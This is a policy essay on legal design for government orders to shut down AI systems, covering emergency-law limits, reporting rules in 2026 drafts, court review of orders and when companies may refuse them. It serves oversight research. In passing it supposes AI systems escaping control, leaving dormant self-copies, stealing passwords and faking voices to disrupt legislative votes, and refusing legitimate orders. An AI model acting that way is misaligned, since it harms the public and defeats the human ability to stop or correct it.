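Jagdish Chadha came to the United States from Kenya and stayed after his student visa expired. The Justice Department let him remain, but the House of Representatives used a "legislative veto" to overturn that decision. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court held that this veto was unconstitutional. To change anyone's legal rights, both houses of Congress must pass a measure and send it to the president, who can veto it. The ruling undermined similar provisions in many other laws, and in 1985 Congress rewrote the emergencies law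 to comply.

As a result, a president can now keep an emergency going with the support of 34 senators. President Trump declared the border-wall emergency on February 15, 2019, and by March 14 majorities in both houses had voted to end it. Under the original law, those votes would have ended it after 27 days, but it lasted 23 months, until President Biden took office.

Two procedures were supposed to make Congress reconsider emergencies regularly. The law requires each house to meet every six months to consider a vote on ending an emergency, but Congress largely ignored this for more than forty years. The law also sets deadlines, totaling about five weeks, for committees and both houses to deal with a resolution to end one. In March 2025, House leaders avoided these deadlines for Trump's new tariff emergencies by adopting a rule that the remaining days of the session did not count as calendar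 days, so the deadlines could not arrive that session.

| Emergency | How long it lasted | How it ended |
|---|---|---|
| South Korea, martial law, 2024 | 6 hours | The Assembly demanded it |
| United States, border wall, 2019 | 23 months | The next president ended it |
| France, terrorist attacks, 2015 | Almost 2 years | It lapsed after six extensions |
| United States, COVID-19, 2020 | 37 months | Congress passed a resolution and the president signed it |
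| United States, September 11 attacks, 2001 | More than 24 years | Presidents have kept renewing it |
| United States, Iran, 1979 | More than 45 years | Presidents have kept renewing it |
| Israel, 1948 | More than 75 years | Parliament has kept renewing it |

These are selected cases, so they don't show what is typical. But France and Israel show that an emergency can last a long time even when the legislature must consent to it. France's parliament approved all six extensions, and before the emergency lapsed it wrote several of the powers into ordinary law.

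Congress can still write a power that ends by default, because *Chadha* restricts how Congress cancels a power but not how long the power lasts. Goitein describes one such law, which lets the president take control of the police in Washington, D.C., for 30 days unless Congress extends it. In 2025 Trump threatened to declare a national emergency to keep control beyond that limit, although such a declaration would not have given him any power over the city's police. His control lapsed when the 30 days ran out that September. National Guard troops stayed in the city under a different authority, which the expiry clause did not affect.

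### Ackerman's rising majorities

Bruce Ackerman's proposal, which he set out in a 2004 article called *The Emergency Constitution*, is an attempt to make every emergency harder to renew than the last time. The president could act alone only while the legislature assembled, for perhaps a week or two. A simple majority could then approve two months. Later extensions would also last two months, but would need 60, 70 and finally 80 per cent. For an emergency that began on March 1, the timetable in Congress might be:

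| Period | Support needed | Senators | Representatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 1 to 14 | President alone | None | None |
| March 15 to May 14 | Majority | 51 | 218 |
| May 15 to July 14 | 60 per cent | 60 | 261 |
| July 15 to September 14 | 70 per cent | 70 | 305 |
| Each two months from September 15 | 80 per cent | 80 | 348 |

By mid-September, 21 senators could end the emergency. Ackerman would also give the opposition a majority on the committees that oversee it, so that members had reliable facts when they voted. The plan relies on fear fading. In the first weeks almost everyone supports the government, so the high thresholds hardly matter. The PATRIOT Act passed the Senate 98 to 1 and won 84 per cent of the vote in the House. After six months, a government would need better evidence to win the same votes.

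A small minority could end a state of emergency while the danger continues, or demand something unrelated in exchange for its votes. If a hostile AI system had left dormant copies on thousands of machines and engineers needed a year to find them, twenty-one senators could stop the search. Congress could avoid this by using the first six months to pass an ordinary law that pays for the search and requires the machines' owners to cooperate. That law would need only the usual majorities and the president's signature.

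A president could also declare a new emergency whenever the old one became too hard to renew. To prevent this, a law would have to treat declarations based on the same facts as one emergency, and a court would probably have to decide whether the facts were the same. That decision is difficult with AI because a second escape by the same model might be a new event or a continuation of the first.

Requiring rising majorities also gives less protection where one party dominates. In March 2020, 137 of Hungary's 199 members of parliament, about 69 per cent, voted to let Viktor Orbán rule by decree. That share would have passed Ackerman's first two votes but fallen just short in the third.

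South Africa's constitution has a milder version of the plan. A state of emergency lasts 21 days, a majority can extend it for up to three months, and every later extension needs 60 per cent. But when COVID-19 arrived, the government declared a "state of disaster" under a different law, which let a minister extend it month by month without a vote. It lasted just over two years. As in Britain, the stricter limits didn't apply because the government used a looser law.

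David Cole objected mainly to another part of the plan, which would let the government briefly detain people without evidence against them individually. An AI law would not need that power. It could keep the rising majorities and shorten the periods, for example to one week for the president alone and 30 days for each vote. The 80 per cent rule would then apply after about three months.

### What the 2026 drafts require

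Legislators can't approve or end an order they don't know about. Yoon did not formally notify the Assembly that he had declared martial law, which the Constitutional Court counted among his violations (Won, 2025, *South Korean Constitutional Court Upholds Impeachment of President Yoon*). Members found out anyway because he announced it on television. An order to a data centre might attract much less attention.

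The British last-resort clause, NC12, would have required a minister who ordered a shutdown to lay a report before Parliament, with the order and the reasons for it, as soon as reasonably practicable and within seven days at most. The minister would also have had to take all reasonable steps to arrange a debate in each House, according to UK Parliament's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*. Every six months the government would have reported on what might cause such emergencies, including AI systems that could escape human oversight.

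The American bill requires less. "Upon an order", the Secretary of Homeland Security must send Congress a report covering the Secretary's determination, each action ordered and the company concerned. The U.S. House text gives no number of hours or days. "Upon" may mean immediately, but a Secretary who took three months could argue that the bill set no deadline. A company, by contrast, has 48 hours to ask for reconsideration. The bill also doesn't name the committees that should get the report, so the report might go unread in an office with no staff to assess it.

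Neither the British nor the American draft gives legislators a vote. The debate in the British draft would at least make the minister answer questions in public, and Parliament could in theory bring down the government over a bad answer. The report in the American draft would not require any further action.

Seven days seems too long to wait for a first report when the order itself might last only one day. The War Powers Resolution's 48 hours would be a reasonable limit. A short notice with the time, target and legal basis could go out within an hour, because the official has already written those things down. For secret operations, the notice could go to the intelligence committees. A fuller account could follow within a week, after engineers had worked out what happened.

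### When the legislature cannot meet

An emergency may occur when the legislature is not in session. The British summer recess usually lasts about six weeks, and NC12 required only a debate as soon as was reasonably practicable. The Civil Contingencies Act is stricter, requiring Parliament to meet within five days if ministers make emergency regulations while it is away. Some American state legislatures are out of session for much longer. The Texas legislature normally meets for 140 days every two years, and only the governor can call it back. A Texas law that required legislative approval within two weeks would therefore need to make the recall automatic. Otherwise, the governor could prevent oversight of the emergency powers by not recalling the legislature.

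Remote voting would help members who are far away. Brazil's Senate voted remotely in March 2020 to recognise a state of calamity, and the US House let absent members vote through colleagues from May 2020 until the end of 2022. But an AI emergency may affect the networks that members would use to vote. An AI system that has stolen members' passwords could cast votes in their names, and a call with a faked voice could persuade them that the Speaker had cancelled the session.

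Forged votes are easier to catch in a legislature than in a general election, because legislators' votes are public. If clerks read out every name and vote, a member whose vote was recorded wrongly can object within minutes. Attacks that keep members from voting are harder to prevent. In June 2017 attackers tried to guess the passwords of British parliamentary email accounts. They got into fewer than 90 of about 9,000, but staff had to cut off remote access, and for a weekend members away from Westminster could not read their email. Legislatures could prepare by agreeing on a meeting place in advance, keeping a telephone list on paper, and arranging radio announcements that do not depend on their own network.

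An emergency law also needs a rule for when members really cannot vote. The War Powers Resolution lifts its 60-day limit when an armed attack makes it physically impossible for Congress to meet. This exception is sensible for a foreign war, but in a domestic AI emergency a president could use it to escape the limit by cutting the legislature's communications and blaming a rogue system. A safer rule might extend an order by a few days only if the presiding officers of both houses, including at least one from the opposition, confirm that members cannot meet.

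During the Cold War, thirty-five American states gave their legislatures emergency powers through "continuity of government" clauses. Frazier explains in *States need to define emergency* that the clauses let legislators take whatever measures are necessary and proper to keep government running after an enemy attack. Voters were thinking of nuclear war. States have rarely used the clauses, and courts have mostly deferred to legislators, so nobody knows whether a cyberattack would count as an enemy attack.

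States' clauses cover different kinds of disaster. Ohio's covers only those "caused by enemy attack" (State of Ohio's *Continuity of government operations in emergencies caused by enemy attack* (1961)), while New York's also covers disasters "natural or otherwise" (New York State Senate's *Continuity of state and local governmental operations in periods of emergency*). If an American company's model escaped by accident and shut down hospitals in both states, New York's legislators could probably use their clause, but Ohio's would have to argue that the accident was an enemy attack.

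The clauses address the worry that only governors can act, but Frazier thinks legislators could stretch "emergency" and "enemy" to suit their politics. Frazier wants states to define those terms or remove the clauses before anyone needs them. New York's clause applies "notwithstanding any other provision" of the state constitution, and a legislature with that much freedom needs a time limit as much as a governor does.

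### Does slow progress in 2026 prove the need for a standing law?

The AI Kill Switch Act had spent 130 days in committee by the end of November 2026, almost three times as long as Congress took to pass the PATRIOT Act after September 11. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) listed no action on that rival bill between its July introduction and September. If neither bill passes before the current Congress ends on January 3, their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

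Supporters could say this proves that Congress acts too slowly to wait for a crisis before legislating. In August 2026, Rep. Ted Lieu argued that the "AI kill switch" bill had to pass that year because AI models were already hacking other companies (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026).

But the delay is poor evidence of how Congress would behave in a disaster. The incidents of 2026 killed nobody and most voters never noticed them, so members had little reason to hurry. Members also disagreed about whether states could go beyond federal rules. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would have stopped states from adding their own duties in areas such as incident reporting, while Lieu wants federal rules to be a minimum that states can exceed, Broadband Breakfast reports. After an AI disaster with thousands of victims, Congress would probably pass something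 within two weeks.

A law that Congress passed during an emergency would probably be too broad. The better reasons for a standing law are therefore that laws written in calm conditions are better, and that a few emergencies would be over before any legislature could vote. Lieu will have more influence over the timing from January, when he becomes chair of the House Democratic caucus and his party takes control of the House. If the bill still can't pass, a committee could hold hearings on a complete draft of an emergency law, including its expiry date and reporting deadlines, and leave it ready for a vote. In a crisis, Congress would then at least have a draft that the executive had not written alone.

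## Court review and refusal after an order is given

A legislature may need days to meet, but a company can start to resist a shutdown order within minutes, by going to court or by refusing to obey. How much a court challenge can achieve depends largely on whether the law lets the order take effect during the challenge and whether it keeps the order in force if nobody rules on the challenge.

If every emergency order had to wait for a court challenge to finish, a company could keep a dangerous system running by suing. The order therefore has to take effect at once, but it doesn't have to stay in force until the company wins. A law can make it lapse after a day unless a judge confirms it. The government then has to find a judge and produce its evidence in that time, and a slow court could cause the order to lapse. If the order instead lasts until a judge overturns it, the company has to go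 to court with its evidence, and its system stays switched off for as long as the court takes.

### One order under three proposals

Suppose an official orders a company to shut down a model at 2 a.m. on a Monday. By breakfast the company's engineers are sure the alarm came from a faulty log, but the official doesn't believe them.

| | AI Kill Switch Act (US) | California's report | Clause NC12 (UK) |
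|---|---|---|---|
| Monday, 2 a.m. | The model goes off | The model goes off | The system or data centre goes off |
| Wednesday, 2 a.m. | Last chance to ask the Secretary to reconsider | Still off, even if a court is reviewing the order | Still off, unless a judge has suspended the order |
| The next Monday | If the Secretary has not answered, the request fails | Still off | Last day for the minister to report to Parliament |
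| Day 60 | Last day to ask a court for review | Still off | The operator can probably still go to court |
| If no court ever rules | Off until the Secretary relents | Off until the state relents | Off until the minister relents and the operator completes a review |

All three proposals leave it to the company to seek court review. Under the American bill, challenges go to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington that hears many cases against government agencies. The text from the U.S. House of Representatives sets no deadline for the court and does not mention suspending the order. Under general federal rules, the judges could still grant a stay, which suspends an order while they consider the case, but the company would have to persuade them.

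The company might do better to skip the Secretary and go straight to court. The D.C. Circuit usually treats a case as premature while an agency is still reconsidering its decision, so a petition to the Secretary could delay the company's lawsuit by five days.

The report behind the recommendations California's governor announced in November would keep a shutdown order in force while a court reviews it, but would let companies contest other corrective orders before complying. Allowing that delay makes sense for an order to improve testing, which can wait. But if an order to slow a model also counted as a corrective order, an official who wanted immediate results might order a full shutdown instead, because the company could delay anything milder.

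The British clause, in Sobel's text, lets the High Court change or cancel measures and order compensation when an operator faces enforcement for neglecting its preparations, for example by not installing shutdown equipment. These remedies look the most generous, but the text does not expressly extend them to the minister's emergency order. An operator who received that order would probably have to use ordinary judicial review, in which English judges can suspend or cancel a decision but seldom award damages. Parliament could easily extend the High Court's powers to cover the order. The data centre would also have to go through a "post-mortem" before reopening, even after a false alarm.

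The American bill offers no compensation. Compensation matters because a company that wins in court after two months cannot undo what its customers lost in that time. Compensation would also give the government a reason to be careful, though a weak one, since taxpayers would pay rather than the official who gave the order.

### How quickly courts have ruled

American courts have recently decided several cases in which the government claimed emergency or national security authority. The table includes the 1952 steel case for comparison.

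| Government action | First ruling | Days after the action | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seizure of steel mills, April 8, 1952 | A judge refused to stop it | 1 | The Supreme Court struck it down on day 55 |
| Deportations under the Alien Enemies Act, March 15, 2025 | A judge ordered a halt | 0 | The Supreme Court lifted the halt on day 23 |
| Worldwide tariffs, April 2, 2025 | Judges refused an immediate halt | 20 | A court held the tariffs unlawful on day 56, and the Supreme Court agreed on day 324 |
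| National Guard in Los Angeles, June 7, 2025 | A judge ordered a halt | 5 | An appeals court suspended the halt within hours |
| Government-wide ban on Anthropic, February 27, 2026 | A judge ordered a halt | 27 | The same judge ruled finally for Anthropic on day 181 |
| Second Pentagon action against Anthropic, March 3, 2026 | Judges refused to suspend it | 36 | The same court upheld it on day 206 |

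A court's first ruling often leaves much of the dispute unresolved. The tariffs stayed in force for almost nine months after a court first held them unlawful, because an appeals court suspended that ruling the next day. Law360's *9th Circ. Blocks Trump's Calif. National Guard Deployment* reports that, in the Los Angeles case, an appeals court upheld a later injunction against the deployment only in October 2026, about 16 months after the deployment began.

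Even a court ruling on the first day can come too late. In March 2025, Judge James Boasberg told the government to turn around planes carrying Venezuelan deportees, but the planes landed anyway and the men went to a prison in El Salvador. A judge could undo an order to pause an AI model, because the company can switch the model back on, but a ruling against an order to delete a model could come too late, as it did for the deportees.

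The courts could have moved faster in the Anthropic cases. The company took ten days to sue over the ban, and Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco took 17 more to block it. In Washington, the court took 28 days to rule on Anthropic's emergency motion, according to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The two sides had finished their written arguments by day 12. A statute could require courts to rule within, say, 72 hours of a company's request for a stay, which should be possible if the judges have an engineer to advise them.

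At their present pace, courts would not rule on most short orders before they expired. The Commerce Department's restrictions on two Anthropic models in June 2026 lasted 18 days, so a ruling that took as long as the one in March would have come too late. American courts also tend to dismiss cases about expired orders. They make an exception for actions that end too soon for review and that the government may well repeat, but a company would have to argue that its case qualified. A shutdown law should state that companies can challenge expired orders. A judge could then examine a long run of one-day pauses together, which is the only way to detect some kinds of harassment.

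### How firmly courts rule

In *Korematsu v. United States* (1944), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of Fred Korematsu, an American citizen who had refused to leave his home. The army had ordered everyone of Japanese ancestry out of much of the West Coast, saying that it could not quickly tell who was loyal. The Court accepted this argument more than two and a half years after the order. Justice Department lawyers knew that other agencies had contradicted the army's reports of signals to enemy ships but did not plainly tell the Court. A federal judge threw out the conviction in 1983 for that reason.

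The Court was far firmer in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952). President Truman had seized most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. The justices ruled 6 to 3 that he had no power to do so, and he returned the mills the same day. They could decide this without secret evidence because the question was whether any law gave him that power. Congress had considered such a power in 1947 and rejected it.

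The tariff case resembled *Youngstown* in that the Supreme Court could decide it without ruling on whether there was really an emergency. The question was whether the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, a 1977 law on economic sanctions, allowed the president to impose tariffs.

A shutdown statute would make court challenges resemble *Korematsu* more than *Youngstown*. In a separate opinion in *Youngstown*, Justice Robert Jackson explained that a president's power is greatest when Congress has authorised the action and lowest when Congress has opposed it. Once Congress passes a law like the AI Kill Switch Act, a company can hardly argue that the Secretary has no power to switch off its model. It has to argue that the model did not do what the Secretary says it did. Judges are most inclined to believe the government on questions like that, so the law also has to guarantee that someone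 on the company's side sees the evidence.

In Anthropic's San Francisco case, Judge Lin found that the government's whole justification for three actions was a four-page memo written after two of them (US District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, 2026). The memo warned that Anthropic might disable its Claude model during a military operation. Anthropic's chief science officer and its head of public sector explained that the company cannot reach a model once the Pentagon has installed it, and the government did not dispute this. Anthropic could answer the memo because the government had filed all its evidence in public. If officials had classified the memo, the judge might have heard only the government's account.

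Lin also relied on the timing of an email. The day after the Pentagon formally named Anthropic a risk to national security, the official who had written the memo told the company that they were "very close" to a new contract. The claim closest to *Youngstown*, that the president had no power to order every agency to stop using Claude, was the one that failed. Anthropic won because the government had punished the company for its speech, given it no chance to respond, and broken the procurement law that officials relied on.

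The government can sometimes act before it hears from a company, but it has to show that the matter is urgent. Lin's example is freezing a suspected terrorist group's money before the group can move it. An AI system that was copying itself would surely count as urgent on the first night, but the government would find it much harder to justify still not having let the company respond by the third week.

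The D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result on much the same events, though under a different procurement law. In April it refused to suspend the Pentagon's action. MeriTalk quotes the judges as weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interference with the military's choice of AI during a war. In September the court upheld the action 2–1. *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (Reuters, 2026) reports that the majority found the action reasonable and rejected the retaliation claim. Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case.

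The American bill would send every challenge to this court. If judges compare one company's lost revenue with a possible catastrophe, the government will defeat nearly every request for a stay, even when the danger is imaginary. The D.C. Circuit's reasoning may not fully apply to a shutdown order, because the Pentagon was choosing its own suppliers, while a shutdown would stop a company from supplying other customers. Still, Congress could tell the judges to count the harm to customers such as hospitals and to ask the government for evidence that the danger is continuing.

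A company can also win its case without getting the shutdown order lifted. In August 2026 the D.C. Circuit held that the government should have given Hesai, a Chinese sensor maker, a chance to respond before listing it as a Chinese military company. According to Lin's account, the court sent the matter back to the government but left the listing in place. Judges do this when they find only a procedural mistake, or when cancelling an order might cause serious disruption. For an AI shutdown, the law could give the government two days to correct such a mistake, after which the order would end.

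### What refusal costs

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon began when the Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes and the company refused to allow two of them, lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to change its mind. The company was free to refuse, since nobody has to accept a contract, and it offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

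The refusal was still expensive. More than a hundred business customers told Anthropic they were worried about the government's actions, and a partner with a multimillion-dollar annual contract switched to a competing model for some federal work. Anthropic estimated that it would lose billions of dollars of revenue in 2026 if the measures took full effect. A smaller company might have given in before a judge could intervene. Lin (2026) granted the injunction but suspended it for seven days.

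One company's refusal also does little if its competitors agree. In 2001 the telephone company Qwest refused to give the National Security Agency its customers' call records without a court order, according to its former chief executive's lawyer. Other telephone companies cooperated with the agency's secret surveillance, and in 2008 Congress protected them from lawsuits over it.

Refusing a shutdown order is riskier than refusing a contract. Under the American bill, a company could be fined up to $540 million for ignoring an order for 27 days, which is how long Anthropic waited for its first ruling. The bill does not state whether the company could avoid the fine by proving at its hearing that the order was unlawful. Once a judge orders the company to comply, it normally has to obey even if the judge is wrong. The Supreme Court applied this rule in 1967 to Martin Luther King Jr. and other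 marchers, who had ignored an Alabama court's injunction without first challenging it.

Federal law forbids agencies from punishing a civil servant for refusing an order that would require breaking the law, but an official who misjudges the law can lose their job. Engineers at private companies depend on state law for protection. In many states, they can sue an employer that fires them for refusing to commit a crime, but the case may take years.

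A refusal can help even if someone else carries out the order. In October 1973 President Nixon wanted to dismiss Archibald Cox, the prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal. The attorney general resigned rather than do it, and the deputy attorney general refused too. The third official in line then dismissed Cox. The refusals delayed the dismissal by only a few hours, but they showed the public that something was badly wrong. Three days later Nixon agreed to hand over the tapes that Cox had demanded.

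In an AI emergency, the most useful refusals may be small ones. A night manager could decline to shut down a data centre until the official gives a name, the relevant section of the law and a written order. An honest official can provide these in two minutes, but a dishonest one has to lie in writing or find a more obedient manager.

Automated compliance would remove this check. If any message with a valid government code triggered a company's shutdown switch, its staff would learn of an order only after it had taken effect. The same would be true if AI systems ran the data centre and followed every properly signed instruction. A company can still automate its own defences, such as closing a connection when someone starts copying a model's weights. But a person should confirm instructions from the government, at least when there are more than a few minutes to spare.

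### When refusal is the danger

Supporters of shutdown powers can reply that the powers are meant for companies that refuse to stop a system voluntarily. Executives may be worried about revenue, or engineers may sincerely believe that there is no need to stop, as OpenAI's staff did on June 27. If the system was copying itself over fast connections, a day's refusal could let one copy become more than a thousand.

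The largest companies could also afford to refuse, because the maximum fine is much smaller than their daily revenue. The people who refuse might be relying on information from the system they are defending, and would not have seen the government's intelligence. Refusal is also open to a democratic objection, because voters can remove a president but not the head of an AI company. In his dispute with Anthropic, Hegseth told the company that the Pentagon's other suppliers would never hold "any veto power" over the department.

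The D.C. Circuit's majority accepted part of this argument. It worried that "overly constrained AI models" might shut down unexpectedly and cause military operations to fail. An AI system trained to refuse bad orders could also refuse good ones, and nobody would have time to argue with it.

These are good reasons to make a company obey a one-day pause first and argue later. They don't apply nearly as well to orders that demand more than stopping. In February Hegseth also threatened to use the Defense Production Act, a law from 1950, to make Anthropic provide its model without restrictions. A company that refuses to run a model for the government doesn't let a dangerous system spread. A law with two tiers of orders could therefore also settle when a company may wait for a judge:

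| Order | May the company wait for a judge? |
|---|---|
| Pause a model for up to a day | No, but it can claim compensation afterwards |
| Keep the model paused for longer | The order lapses unless a judge extends it |
| Delete the model or hand over its weights | Yes |
| Run the model for the government | Yes |

This rule fails in one important case. Two days before an election, an official might order a company to pause the model that an opposition party is using, giving a reason that the company's engineers know is false. Because the order only requires a short pause, the engineers would break the law by refusing, even though refusing would be right.

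A legislature could deal with this by cancelling the penalty for refusal if a court later finds that the official lied about the evidence. An honest mistake would not be enough, because companies would then refuse any order they doubted and hope a court agreed. Engineers would still take a serious risk by refusing, because they might be unable to prove the lie. But engineers who could see from the logs that nothing had happened would have a reason to save a copy of them and leave the model running.
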